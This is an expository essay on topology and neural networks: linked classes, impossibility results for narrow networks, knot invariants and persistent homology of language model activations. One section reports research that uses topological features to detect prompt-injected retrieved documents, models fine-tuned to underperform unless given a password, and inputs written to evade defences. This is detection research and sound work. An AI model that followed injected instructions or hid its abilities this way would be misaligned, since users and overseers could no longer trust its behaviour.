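Random projections roughly show how much the links depend on the choice of three coordinates. They produced links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for principal components. Deer–dog was linked in all 20 random projections and frog–ship in 11. Ren and Lim point out that the order of the pairs is roughly preserved. This is evidence against the links being a quirk of one projection, but classes that overlap more would also link more often in any projection.

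In the control, principal components linked 21 pairs, whereas in the main study every pair was linked at least twice. The settings must have differed, and the two sets of results are hard to compare without knowing those settings.

Even a genuine link in the projection would not limit these networks, because they receive all 3,072 coordinates and two loops can have a linking number only in three dimensions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a ReLU network of width 3,072 to fail to separate birds from deer.

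Ren and Lim also prove a version of the theorem for autoencoders, which pass a wide input through a narrow layer. This version requires both classes to lie in a flat slice of the input space with no more dimensions than the narrow layer has units. The study had to project the photographs because they do not lie in a three-dimensional slice, as a layer of width 3 would require.

### How large the accuracy gaps are

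Ren and Lim report a 1.2-point advantage for nonmonotone activations on deer–dog, based on the best activation of each type (90.8% against 89.6%). That is 24 of the 2,000 test images. The difference between the averages is 1.6 points, partly because SELU did badly. The smallest difference, between Swish and ReLU, is 0.5 points, or ten images. The published figures don't include the spread across random starts, so it is unclear whether retraining would change the order.

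If the seven activations were ranked at random, the three nonmonotone ones would take the top three places with probability 1/35. The result is weaker evidence than this probability implies, because GELU, Mish and Swish are nearly the same function, and testing all three is little more than testing one activation three times.

The control pair, frog–ship, is also too easy. On deer–dog, GELU made about 12% fewer errors than ReLU. ReLU's error rate on frog–ship is only 2.2%, so the same reduction there would be about 0.25 points, or five images. The experiment could not have detected an effect that small, so not finding one does not show that GELU's advantage depends on linking. An unlinked pair as difficult as deer–dog would be a better control.

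The results by distance look more specific to linking. The published distance ranges overlap, so the table below separates them by subtraction.

| Distance from the linked loops | Test images | ReLU (%) | GELU (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10ε | 31 | 90.6 | 97.1 | 6.5 |
| 10ε to 20ε | 212 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 2.4 |
| 20ε to 50ε | 948 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 1.9 |
| Over 50ε | 809 | 90.6 | 91.4 | 0.8 |

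The gap shrinks with distance, but 6.5% of 31 images is only two images. The gaps in the other three ranges differ by less than two points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

The ReLU column is more informative than the gap between GELU and ReLU. A monotone network that cannot unlink two classes should make its errors near the link, as Ren and Lim argue for their synthetic spheres. But on the photographs, ReLU was exactly as accurate within 10ε of the loops as beyond 50ε. The gap is large near the loops because GELU did unusually well on those 31 images.

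### Tests that would settle more

Several of the missing checks need only the existing images and code. The table lists them as questions to ask about any claim that two classes are linked.

| Question | Test on CIFAR-10 | Result that would support linking |
|---|---|---|
| Do meaningless labels produce links? | Shuffle the labels of two classes, keeping all copies of a photograph together | The true classes link at smaller ε than the shuffled ones |
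| Do clouds without holes link as often? | Replace each class by a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance in the three coordinates | The real classes link at smaller ε than the Gaussian ones |
| Does the result depend on the threshold? | Run every threshold on many fresh samples of photographs | The ranking of the pairs stays the same across thresholds |
| Is similarity of meaning responsible? | Compute the correlation within the 24 mixed pairs only | Linking still predicts confusion |
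| Does linking affect monotone networks in particular? | Compare linked and unlinked pairs on which GELU is equally accurate | ReLU does worse only on the linked pairs |

The Gaussian test is probably the most useful of these. A Gaussian cloud is a solid blob, so two overlapping clouds have no true linking number. If they appear linked as often as the deer and dog classes do, the classes' means and covariances are enough to explain the result.

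None of these tests measures how a network transforms linked classes. Ren and Lim tracked linking through hidden layers only for synthetic rings. For photographs, one could train a network with a layer of width 3 and measure linking at that layer without a projection. If the classes there are linked and clearly apart, the theorem applies to the later layers, provided they are also narrow and monotone. With only three coordinates, the classes may well overlap, in which case linking is not the obstacle.

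An intervention would be an even stronger test. Suppose two classes are linked and disjoint in a layer of width 3. One could freeze the network up to that layer, slide one class until the two are no longer linked, and train new narrow layers on both the original and the unlinked data. The slide preserves the shape of each class, and it can be chosen to keep the smallest distance between them the same, as with the interlocked and side-by-side rings in an earlier section. If linking is the obstacle, ReLU should perform as well as GELU after the slide. If GELU is simply easier to train, it should still perform better.

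Even this test would not isolate linking perfectly, because sliding the classes apart also makes them linearly separable. A second comparison should use classes that are unlinked but still curved around each other.

### Can topology explain without being a cause?

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that topological explanations are legitimate even though they are not causal. This is a reply to the possible objection that a linking number cannot explain a network's errors because it is an abstract property and does not raise or lower any activation. Rabiza adopts four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić.

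1. Something has a topological property.
2. Something, often the same thing, has an observable property.
3. If the topological property had been different, the observable one would have been different too.
4. The topological property answers the question of why the observable one holds.

The third condition separates explanation from correlation. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but forcing the needle up would not prevent one. Rabiza accepts several ways of meeting the condition, including experiments, simulations and mathematical proof. Studies that report only a correlation provide what Rabiza calls "candidate explanations".

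Rabiza uses Olah's disc and ring to show how a proof can explain a network's failure. A network that is too narrow must fail whatever its weights, so we can understand the failure without tracing any causal process. This argument is persuasive, and it applies equally to the interlocked rings. No width-3 ReLU network can separate them perfectly, but a single plane can once they are slid apart.

However, Rabiza overgeneralizes from the example in stating that n-dimensional data sets cannot be classified without n + 1 hidden units. Many data sets are already linearly separable, and a network that can fold its input separates the disc from the ring at width 2.

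For a case without a proof, Rabiza describes an experiment by Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019). They had found that the filters in the first layer of image classifiers tend to form a loop of edge detectors at every angle. They then trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters, or left trainable. The networks with the ideal loop did best on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. Rabiza considers this some of the clearest evidence in the field, but notes that it shows only that adding the loop helps, because nobody removed a loop that a network had learned. Rabiza also concedes that changing a topological property usually changes other properties.

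The CIFAR-10 study fails the first condition of this standard. Rabiza distinguishes a topological property from the graph or diagram that represents it, and holds that only the property can explain anything. The study detected links in neighbour graphs built in a three-dimensional projection, and Ren and Lim do not claim that the classes are linked in the original 3,072 dimensions. The third condition cannot be tested until someone finds a link between the classes at the width where a network separates them.

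## Links among three or more classes, and knots

Three or more classes can be linked as a group even when every pair has linking number 0. The first section gave the Borromean rings as an example, and we can build them from ellipses in three perpendicular planes:

- A(t) = (2 cos t, sin t, 0)
- B(t) = (0, 2 cos t, sin t)
- C(t) = (sin t, 0, 2 cos t)

C crosses A's flat disc at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), in opposite directions, so the two crossings cancel. B does not cross A's disc. In the same way, A crosses B's disc twice and B crosses C's disc twice, so all three linking numbers are 0.

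If we remove any one ring, we can separate the other two. Without C, for example, nothing crosses A's disc, so A can shrink across it and move away from B. With all three rings present, we can't separate any of them from the others. An algorithm that tests only pairs would correctly find no linked pair but miss that the three rings are linked together. Testing every triple requires more tests, since ten classes form 45 pairs but 120 triples.

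### Milnor's triple invariant

John Milnor introduced higher-order linking numbers in 1954 to detect arrangements such as the Borromean rings. He derived them from the link group, which describes the routes a closed curve can take around the other curves.

1. Pull A and B apart, letting C stretch as needed, and span each of them with a disc so that the two discs do not meet.
2. Travel once around C and write a letter for each disc it crosses: a for A's disc and b for B's. Write a⁻¹ or b⁻¹ for a crossing in the opposite direction.
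3. Delete neighbouring opposites such as a a⁻¹. They mean that C went through a disc and came straight back, so we can pull that stretch of C out again.
4. Count the ways to choose an a-letter that comes before a b-letter, multiplying the two signs each time.

The words from the second step, with the cancellation rule from the third, form the link group of A and B. The word for C is a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹. Each letter occurs once in each direction, so the linking numbers are 0. But no neighbouring letters cancel, so C cannot be pulled free. The count in the fourth step is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, from the pairs (a, b), (a, b⁻¹) and (a⁻¹, b⁻¹). For a curve that can be pulled free, the word cancels completely and the count is 0.

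The starting point on C does not matter here, but it would if C were linked with A or B. For example, the word a b gives a count of 1, but starting one letter later gives b a, which has a count of 0. The triple invariant is therefore defined only up to multiples of the greatest common divisor of the three linking numbers, as Davis and Park (2026) explain in *Lifting Milnor Invariants for 3-Component Links*. If one of the linking numbers is 1, the triple invariant gives no information.

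Davis and Park also describe a way to calculate it with surfaces, which we can apply to the three ellipses.

1. Find a surface with edge A that avoids B and C. A's flat disc almost works, but C crosses it twice. Cut a small hole around each crossing and join the holes with a tube that encloses half of C.
2. Find a surface with edge B that avoids A. Cut two holes in B's disc at (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and join them with a tube around the half of A where x is positive.
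3. Find where the two surfaces cross. They meet in a D-shaped loop in the plane z = 0, which runs along the y-axis and returns just inside A.
4. Compute the linking number of this loop with C. C crosses the plane once inside the loop, at (1, 0, 0), and once outside it, at (−1, 0, 0), so the linking number is 1 or −1.

The sign depends on the directions of the curves. If three rings lie far apart, their flat discs do not meet, so the triple invariant is 0.

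### Three classes that a narrow network cannot separate

The impossibility theorem for two linked classes extends to the Borromean rings. The argument below derives this extension from lemmas in Ren and Lim's paper, which does not state it as a theorem. It assumes the same conditions as the two-class theorem, with no layer wider than 3.

The argument relies on the standard fact that a link homotopy, which allows self-crossings, does not change the triple invariant. This is easy to see for C, because its word depends only on the order in which C crosses the discs, not on whether C crosses itself. Swapping the rings changes at most the sign of the invariant, so the same holds for A and B.

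Suppose that a network of this kind classifies the three complete rings perfectly. Their images must then stay disjoint at every layer.

1. At the readout, the region where one class has the highest score is convex, and the three regions do not overlap. Each class can therefore shrink to a point inside its own region, so the final images are link homotopic to three separate points.
2. An invertible matrix preserves the arrangement of the rings or turns it into its mirror image.
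3. For a monotone activation, use the straight-line motion from the two-class proof. That proof compares only two points at a time, so the motion is a link homotopy for any number of classes, up to a reflection.
4. Suppose a matrix maps some direction v to zero and the three images remain disjoint. Slide B a distance L along v and C a distance 2L. The images do not change, so the rings cannot touch during the slide. If L is large enough, parallel planes separate all three, and each can shrink to a point.

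In every case, the Borromean rings or their mirror image would be link homotopic to three separate points. Their triple invariant would then be 0, but it is actually 1 or −1. Therefore no such network, however deep, can classify the three rings perfectly.

The first step does not require perfect classification. The classes can shrink to points without touching if a plane separates each of the three pairs. So at every layer of such a network, at least one pair of classes is not linearly separable, even though all three pairwise linking numbers are 0 at the input. A linear probe trained on that pair would detect the failure, but one could not explain it using a pairwise linking number.

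The obstruction disappears if two of the rings share a label. If B and C belong to the same class, C can shrink across its flat disc, passing through B but never touching A, after which A and B can be separated. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a network that distinguishes A from everything else.

It also does not apply to networks that can fold. Replacing x with its absolute value turns A and C into half-ellipses, each traced out and back along the same path, and the three images stay disjoint. A and C can then shrink along themselves, so a single fold removes the obstruction, though later layers still have to make the classes linearly separable.

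One extra unit is enough for three or more classes, as it is for two. If the wider network sends each class i to values z close to the number i, a linear readout can then classify the inputs by giving class i the score iz − i²/2, which is highest when i is the whole number nearest to z.

As with two rings, the argument rules out classifying every point of the complete classes correctly, but it doesn't limit how close to perfect the accuracy can be. It also applies only to narrow layers. In the surface calculation, closed shapes of dimensions p, q and r can have a triple invariant in width d only if p + q + r = 2d − 3. If each class varies in at most 20 independent ways, triple linking is possible only up to width 31, compared with 41 for ordinary linking.

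### The Whitehead link

The two loops of the Whitehead link have linking number 0 but cannot be separated unless one of them passes through itself. If we span one loop with a disc, the other loop crosses the disc once in each direction, giving the word a a⁻¹. This word cancels, so the second loop can shrink to a point if it is allowed to pass through itself.

The link-homotopy argument therefore does not rule out a network that separates the Whitehead link. Yang defines two classes as linked if every deformation that carries them into two separate balls makes them touch on the way. The Whitehead link is unlinked by this definition.

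Some narrow networks still cannot separate the Whitehead link, because their layers never let a class cross itself. This too is a derivation. Tanh and leaky ReLU are strictly increasing, so they never merge two points, even partway through the straight-line motion. Together with invertible matrices, they preserve the type of the link up to a mirror image. A non-invertible matrix doesn't help, because it makes the images of the two loops intersect. If the images were disjoint, one loop could slide away from the other without changing shape, which is impossible for the Whitehead link.

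ReLU is different because it can merge points within a class. These arguments do not settle whether a ReLU network of width 3 can use this to separate the Whitehead link. The table summarises what the arguments imply for networks of width 3 without skip connections.

| Arrangement of classes | Pairwise linking numbers | Tanh or leaky ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopf link | 1 or −1 | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |
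| Borromean rings, three labels | 0 | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |
| Whitehead link | 0 | Cannot separate | Not settled |

### A knotted class

A single closed curve can also be knotted. The simplest knot is the trefoil, for example

(sin t + 2 sin 2t, cos t − 2 cos 2t, −sin 3t)

Suppose one class has the shape of this trefoil and another lies above the plane z = 2. The trefoil's third coordinate never exceeds 1, so the plane separates the two classes and the knot does not need to be untied. The same is true of any other knot, because every knot fits inside a ball on one side of a plane.

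The knot type of a class therefore does not prevent a linear readout from classifying it. A tanh network with invertible matrices would keep the trefoil knotted through every layer and could still classify it perfectly. Separability depends on how the other class runs around the knot, that is, on how the two classes are linked. In width 4, every closed curve can be unknotted, so knot type no longer distinguishes one curve from another.

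### Finer invariants

Ren and Lim have announced a sequel, *Topology of deep neural networks II*, on link groups, Milnor's invariants and knot types. They cite it as a 2026 preprint, but no public copy seems to be available as of early December 2026. Nobody appears to have published measurements of Milnor's invariants on representations learned by a network.

Topologists have developed invariants that work where Milnor's are undefined. In *Bar Cohomology of Links*, Friedman, Gadish and colleagues (2026) start from surfaces that span each curve, find where these surfaces cross, span the crossings with further surfaces, and repeat. They record the results in one algebraic structure instead of a list of numbers.

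Their main example has three rings, each linked once with the other two, and a fourth ring that is unlinked from each of them. Milnor's triple invariant is undefined for the three linked rings, and his invariants can't show whether the fourth ring passes through the gap in the middle. The new invariant can, because the crossings of the three rings' discs form the edge of a surface across the gap, and one can check whether the fourth ring pierces that surface.

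This extra information would not strengthen the impossibility result for classifiers. If the four rings were four classes, their pairwise linking numbers would already show that a narrow monotone network cannot separate them. The new invariant could be more useful for comparing two layers that both contain linked classes. But Friedman and colleagues prove only that it stays the same when the whole surrounding space is deformed. A ReLU layer can merge points within a class, so a change in the invariant between layers would not necessarily indicate a mistake.

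### Knot data analysis

In *Knot data analysis using multiscale Gauss link integral*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2023) divide the Gauss integral into local contributions. They cut each curve into segments and compute the integral for every pair of segments. The results form a matrix whose entries add up to the linking number.

For the Hopf link, they cut each circle into four equal arcs. The halves of the circles that pass through each other account for about −0.57 of the total of −1. To study the curves at different scales, they keep only pairs of segments whose distance falls within a chosen range. Summing a segment's remaining entries gives one feature per range.

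The paper applies this method to protein flexibility, using a protein's folded shape to predict how much each atom moves. Over 364 proteins, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.76 with measurements from X-ray experiments, compared with 0.67 for the best of three earlier methods.

I would not give much weight to the smallest proteins in this test. Several with 6 to 18 amino acids have a reported correlation of 1.0. The method uses 22 distance ranges, so fitting the features to each protein separately could produce a perfect match for proteins this small without predicting anything.

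The success is also weak evidence about linking, because a protein chain is an open curve and Shen and colleagues used absolute values, which prevent opposite crossings from cancelling. Their features therefore measure how closely the chain winds around itself, and this winding changes when the chain bends.

The review *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning Beyond Persistent Homology* (2025) says the method was designed for one-dimensional curves such as knots, links and tangles. Persistent Khovanov homology, which tracks a finer knot invariant across scales, also needs curves or tangles as input. To use either on a classifier, one would first have to extract loops from the class point clouds, which risks producing false links. On synthetic rings, where the curves are known, the segment matrix could show which parts of two classes contribute most to their linking number.

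### Networks that seem to recognise knots

Several groups have trained networks to identify the knot or link without these calculations and reported accuracies above 95%, but *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (Mihajlovic and Michieletto, 2026) found that the networks relied on features that are not topological.

The earlier studies trained networks on knots from simulations of polymers, which are long, flexible molecules. The simulated forces keep the curves in a narrow range of shapes, so trefoils and unknotted loops differ in their writhe, the Gauss integral of a curve with itself. Writhe measures how much a curve coils, and it can change while the knot stays the same.

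Mihajlovic and Michieletto measured how much information the writhe gives about the knot type. In the low-temperature simulations it was 0.69 (ln 2), the maximum for two equally common types, so a network could reach almost perfect accuracy from the writhe alone. They then wrote a sampler, GEOKNOT, that produces both types with a wide range of shapes, and the information fell to 0.03.

Their networks distinguished trefoils from unknotted loops in simulated polymers with 99.9% accuracy, using the coordinates of the points. The same kind of network, trained and tested on GEOKNOT, reached 49.9%, no better than guessing. Giving it the matrix of writhe contributions raised its accuracy to 67.2%.

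They also tested three published networks without retraining them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input to the published network | Knot types it can choose from | Simulated polymers | GEOKNOT | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writhe matrix | 5 | 100.0 | 52.3 | 20 |
| Coordinates | 5 | 100.0 | 31.6 | 20 |
| Coordinates and bond vectors | 8 | 97.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 |

The clearest evidence that the network was not computing a topological invariant comes from deforming individual curves. Researchers took unknotted loops that the network had labelled as trefoils and gradually relaxed them, checking that they stayed unknotted. The network's label changed once the writhe fell below about 3, whereas a topological invariant would have stayed constant.

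The writhe matrix contained enough information to give a better answer than the trained networks did. A fixed formula that sums products of pairs of its entries distinguished the GEOKNOT trefoils from the unknotted loops with about 98% accuracy.

In *Writhe-Based Polymer Link Classification Using Machine Learning*, Beda, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish six two-component links with 97% accuracy. Accuracy was still 94% after they removed the linking number and total writhe from the input, so the network used other information too. A second network distinguished the Whitehead link from its mirror image with 97% accuracy, using only the contributions between the two components, which add up to 0.

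To do this, the network may have learned a finer invariant, or it may have used traces of the links' starting shape. The two components of the Whitehead link are interchangeable, but their distributions of writhe visibly differed in the simulations because the links had not moved freely enough to lose those traces. Beda and colleagues acknowledge this bias and leave the Borromean rings to future work.

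Networks may do better when the input describes crossings instead of positions. In *Learning Topological Invariance*, Halverson and Ruehle (2025) represent each knot as a braid word, a list of which strand crosses over which, and train networks to map different words for the same knot to the same point. These maps correlate strongly with the Goeritz matrix, a known source of knot invariants. Success still depends on the invariant. In *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants*, Lindsay and Ruehle (2025) could not train a network to predict the Arf invariant, which is always 0 or 1.

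Loops extracted from a class point cloud look nothing like simulated polymers, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on polymers to classify them correctly. Calculating an invariant directly is safer. Anyone who still uses a trained network should check that its output stays the same when the test curves are deformed without crossing.

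## Topological measurements of language models compared with linear probes

The mid-sized language model Llama 3 8B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Several groups have computed barcodes from such vectors to see how the shape of a point cloud changes with the input, with training or with depth. All of these barcodes are intrinsic, because each describes the shape of one cloud but not its position relative to others. A linear probe uses the position of one class relative to another and depends little on the shape of each. Barcodes and probes could complement each other, but only one of the studies below compares them directly, and it uses them for different tasks.

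### Barcodes of clean and poisoned inputs

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: two versions each of Phi-3 and Llama 3, plus Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They used a dataset of more than 62,000 inputs, each combining a user's request with a retrieved document. An input is "poisoned" if the document contains an extra instruction that the user did not write, and "clean" otherwise. They represented each input by its last token's vector.

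At each of five layers, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 clean activations and 64 samples of 4,096 poisoned ones. They computed a Vietoris–Rips barcode for every sample in degrees 0 and 1, which took about 37 seconds each on a graphics processor, and summarised it in 41 numbers:

- Seven statistics (mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles) for each of five quantities: the deaths of components, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of loops.
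- The number of bars, their total length and their persistence entropy, in each degree.

Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total length is divided among the bars. If bar i has a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy is close to 0 if one bar has nearly all the length, and reaches its maximum, ln N, if all N bars are equally long.

Poisoned inputs usually produced barcodes in which components merged at larger scales and loops were fewer but lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", although the points are farther apart. However, the number of loops changed in no consistent direction in Llama 3 70B, and in the last layer of Phi-3-mini the poisoned samples had 136 more loops on average.

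Two of the three changes could come from size alone, since enlarging a cloud lengthens its bars without changing the number of loops. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops in the poisoned samples appeared 14.7 units later, closed 15.1 units later and lasted 0.32 units longer, as expected from a larger cloud. The same layer also had 166 fewer loops, which is better evidence of a change in shape.

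The mean death in degree 0 was the most informative feature at every layer of Mistral 7B. It equals the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, so it measures how widely the points are spaced. Poisoned inputs contain a second task drawn from any of several collections, and that variety could widen the spacing even if the added instructions were harmless. Adding equally varied harmless instructions to the clean documents would test this.

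The pattern was weaker in a second experiment, which used versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama 3 8B, the underperforming state had 3 to 135 fewer loops at each of the five layers. In Mistral 7B, the differences in when loops appeared and how long they lasted changed sign in the deeper layers.

Fay and colleagues also tested inputs that people had written to evade existing defences, and found 4 loops, compared with 12 for clean inputs. However, the barcode for the evasive inputs had only 50 bars in degree 0, while the clean barcode had 64. Each distinct point starts one such bar, so the point cloud for the evasive inputs seems to have had fewer points, which alone would reduce the number of loops.

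### A single input against 4,096

To compare barcodes with linear methods, Fay and colleagues trained three kinds of linear classifier on raw activations from Mistral 7B. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Layer | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Linear discriminant analysis | Barcode features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
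| 16, 24 and 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They conclude that the barcodes generally do better than linear probes, particularly in early layers. But the probes had to label one activation at a time, while the barcode classifier labelled a sample of 4,096 activations, all from the same class. If a probe is right only 55% of the time on each class and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 4,096 inputs is almost never wrong.

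The barcode classifier's training and test samples must also share many activations. Each class has 64 samples of 4,096 activations, or 262,144 in total, which is more than four times the size of the whole collection.

From layer 8 onward, a linear probe detects poisoned inputs at least as well as topological measurements do, and it needs only one input. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that probes separate the classes accurately, and present barcodes as a way to describe how the classes differ. Barcodes have the advantage here of not depending on the choice of coordinates, so they can be used to compare models of different widths, whereas a probe's weights apply only to the model and layer that produced them.

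Another analysis produces a barcode for each input. It plots every neuron as a point in the plane, using its activations in one layer and the next as coordinates. In Mistral 7B, the total length of the loops was greater for clean inputs in early layers and for poisoned inputs in later ones. Llama 3 8B showed a similar reversal, but Phi-3-mini did not. Randomly re-pairing the neurons removed the difference. This method would allow a fair comparison with a probe, but the published comparison uses only the barcodes of whole samples.

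In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai and colleagues (2026) applied persistent homology to attention maps, the tables of weights a transformer uses to combine tokens. Adversarial inputs changed the loops and voids in models including BERT and RoBERTa. The resulting barcodes are also intrinsic, and they describe relations between the tokens of an input rather than a cloud of inputs.

### Barcodes during fine-tuning

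In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used the same 41 features to follow models through training. They fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B on answers that people had preferred as helpful, answers that people had preferred as harmless, or a mixture of both. Phi-3-mini had already been trained to follow instructions, while the other three were base models, trained only to predict text.

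At each saved checkpoint, the researchers recorded the last token's vector for the same 750 prompts, 250 of each of three kinds. They measured the speed of change by the Wasserstein distance between the loop barcodes of successive checkpoints, which is the least total change needed to turn one barcode into the other.

Most of the change came early. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, more of the change occurred in the first third of training than would be expected if the checkpoints were in random order. Measured at checkpoints every five steps, the rate of change peaked at steps 15 to 20 in Gemma and at steps 5 to 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral. The peak recurred when three of the models were retrained with new random seeds.

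Three simpler measures, the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between points, also changed quickly during this initial burst. In Gemma, the centre and variance had largely stopped changing by about step 35, whereas the barcodes kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues infer that persistent homology detects reorganisation that the simpler measures miss. Noise could also explain the difference, because the Wasserstein distance adds up small changes in hundreds of short bars, while random movements of individual points largely cancel in an average. Adding a little random noise to the activations of one checkpoint would show how much of the later change in the barcodes is more than noise.

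After fine-tuning, the activations were hard to distinguish from high-dimensional noise by their degree 0 entropy alone. Their entropies were close to that of a noise baseline, a cloud of random Gaussian points with the same size and width, which had about 238 loops and a degree 0 entropy of about 5.07. Each sample had 160 points and so 159 finite bars in degree 0. Entropy is highest when all the bars are equal in length, and for 159 bars that maximum is ln 159, or about 5.07, so the random cloud's bars were almost equal in length.

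The three kinds of training data were indistinguishable during the early burst. With three seeds for each kind, a permutation test gave p-values of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998 in the three models. Values this close to 1 mean that random regroupings of the nine runs nearly always differed more than the true groups did, probably because the random seed mattered more than the data. Each true group contains one run per seed, so the effects of the seeds balance out, while a random group may contain the same seed twice. Shuffling the labels only among runs with the same seed would be a more sensitive test.

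By the end of training the runs had diverged, and a few loop features in Gemma differed by one to two standard deviations. All three runs changed in similar directions, and the one on harmless data usually changed most. But there was only one full run for each kind of data, so these differences could be ordinary variation between runs. Malhotra and colleagues recognise that a permutation test is impossible here, because swapping the labels of three single runs leaves the test statistic unchanged. They also show that treating overlapping samples from one cloud as independent observations greatly exaggerates significance, and they avoid doing this.

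A classifier trained on the 41 features could tell the runs apart by steps 50 to 100, even in models that still refused only 2–3% of harmful requests. The study did not include a linear probe on the raw activations. One would probably have succeeded too, because fine-tuning moves the centre of the activation cloud, a shift that barcodes do not capture but a probe can use.

### Following holes from layer to layer

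Ordinary persistent homology treats each layer separately, so it cannot show whether a loop at layer 10 is the same loop as one at layer 9. Zigzag persistence can track loops across layers, usually by building one complex per layer and comparing neighbouring layers through the simplices they share.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, apply it as follows.

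1. Represent each prompt by its last token's vector at every layer.
2. At each layer, join every prompt to its four nearest neighbours, and fill in triangles and higher simplices wherever all the points are joined.
3. Between each pair of adjacent layers, insert the complex of simplices that occur in both.
4. Follow each hole through this sequence. Its bar runs from the layer where it appears to the layer where it disappears.

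The inserted complexes are necessary because persistent homology requires each complex to contain the next or be contained in it, and the complexes from two layers generally do not meet this requirement. Suppose prompts A, B, C and D form a loop of four edges at layer 1. The loop survives at layer 2 if all four edges remain and no diagonal appears. If an edge between A and C appears at layer 3, two triangles fill the loop and its bar ends. The bar would also end if A and B stopped being neighbours and no other shared path closed the loop.

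The length of a bar measures how long prompts keep their relative positions. Gardinazzi and colleagues found four phases in 32-layer Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models. The early layers rearranged the prompts quickly, and loops that formed in the middle layers lasted longest. Later layers made smaller adjustments, and the last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again.

They used this to choose which layers to remove from a model. Their rule removes the layers where a score for the survival of short-lived loops is within 10% of its maximum. They compared it with two methods based on the similarity of adjacent layers, removing the same number of layers with each. Their rule gave higher accuracy in five of eleven tests, equal accuracy in three and lower accuracy in three. Removing layers reduced accuracy considerably with every method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama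 3 fell from 65.1% to 53.4%.

Zigzag persistence is intrinsic in this application because it treats all prompts as one point cloud. The share of each prompt's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next would be a better baseline than a linear probe, which would have no labels to predict. Neighbour graphs contain many loops that surround no real hole, and Gardinazzi and colleagues chose four neighbours because that gave the most holes. Much of what they tracked may therefore be changes in which prompts are neighbours, which one can count without topology.

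### Features instead of raw activations

The forum post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* finds little in the raw activations of language models, but it gives no measurements or reasons. One likely reason is that an activation encodes many properties of a text at once. The distance between two activations combines differences in topic, grammar, position and other properties, so differences in the others can hide a loop that involves only one property, as with the noisy circle in the section on point clouds.

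A sparse autoencoder separates these contributions into features, each with its own direction. The post uses cosine similarity to compare the features that OpenAI published for GPT-2-small. It then applies a variant of Mapper, a method that divides data into overlapping groups, draws a node for each group, and joins two nodes if their groups share members.

In one part of the graph, three neighbouring groups respond to different ways of expressing a relationship. They run from phrases such as "attributed to", through words such as "connect" and "link", to phrases such as "in conjunction with". A follow-up comment describes a large group of features that respond to the previous token. The automatically generated explanations of most of these features were wrong.

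These are illustrations and do not test whether the model uses the arrangement. The graph is an intrinsic description of the set of features. A linear probe could detect any one property that a feature represents, but would not show which features resemble one another. Ordinary clustering by cosine similarity might show these resemblances as well as Mapper does.

### Circles of days and months

The best-known shape in language model representations is a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension, and found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

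A linear probe can identify the day, because if seven points lie evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. Two linear probes, one for each coordinate of the plane, would recover the whole circle. But no single direction can put the days in order. Along the line from Monday through the centre, for instance, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday.

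A single direction also fails as a way to change the model's answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line from one answer to another.

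The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line, because the line cuts through the inside of the circle. Each path's score measures how far the model's outputs strayed from its usual ones, so lower is better.

| Concept | Shape of the curve | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | Loop | 0.93 | 0.34 |
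| Months | Loop | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | Open curve | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | Open curve | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Following the curve instead of a straight path reduced the score by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0 for all four concepts, which is good evidence that shape matters. Letters and ages form open curves, which have no hole and have the same Betti numbers as a straight segment, so intrinsic topology would not predict that a straight path fails for them. The failure depends on how the curve bends in the surrounding space, an extrinsic geometric property that linking numbers do not measure.

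*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives another example without a loop. In a model whose predictions followed a normal distribution, straight-line steering from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution much too wide by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along the curve of natural activations kept the distribution's width nearly constant.

### Is the circle continuous?

A fitted curve passes through every point between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the model uses those points. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points in between mean anything, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

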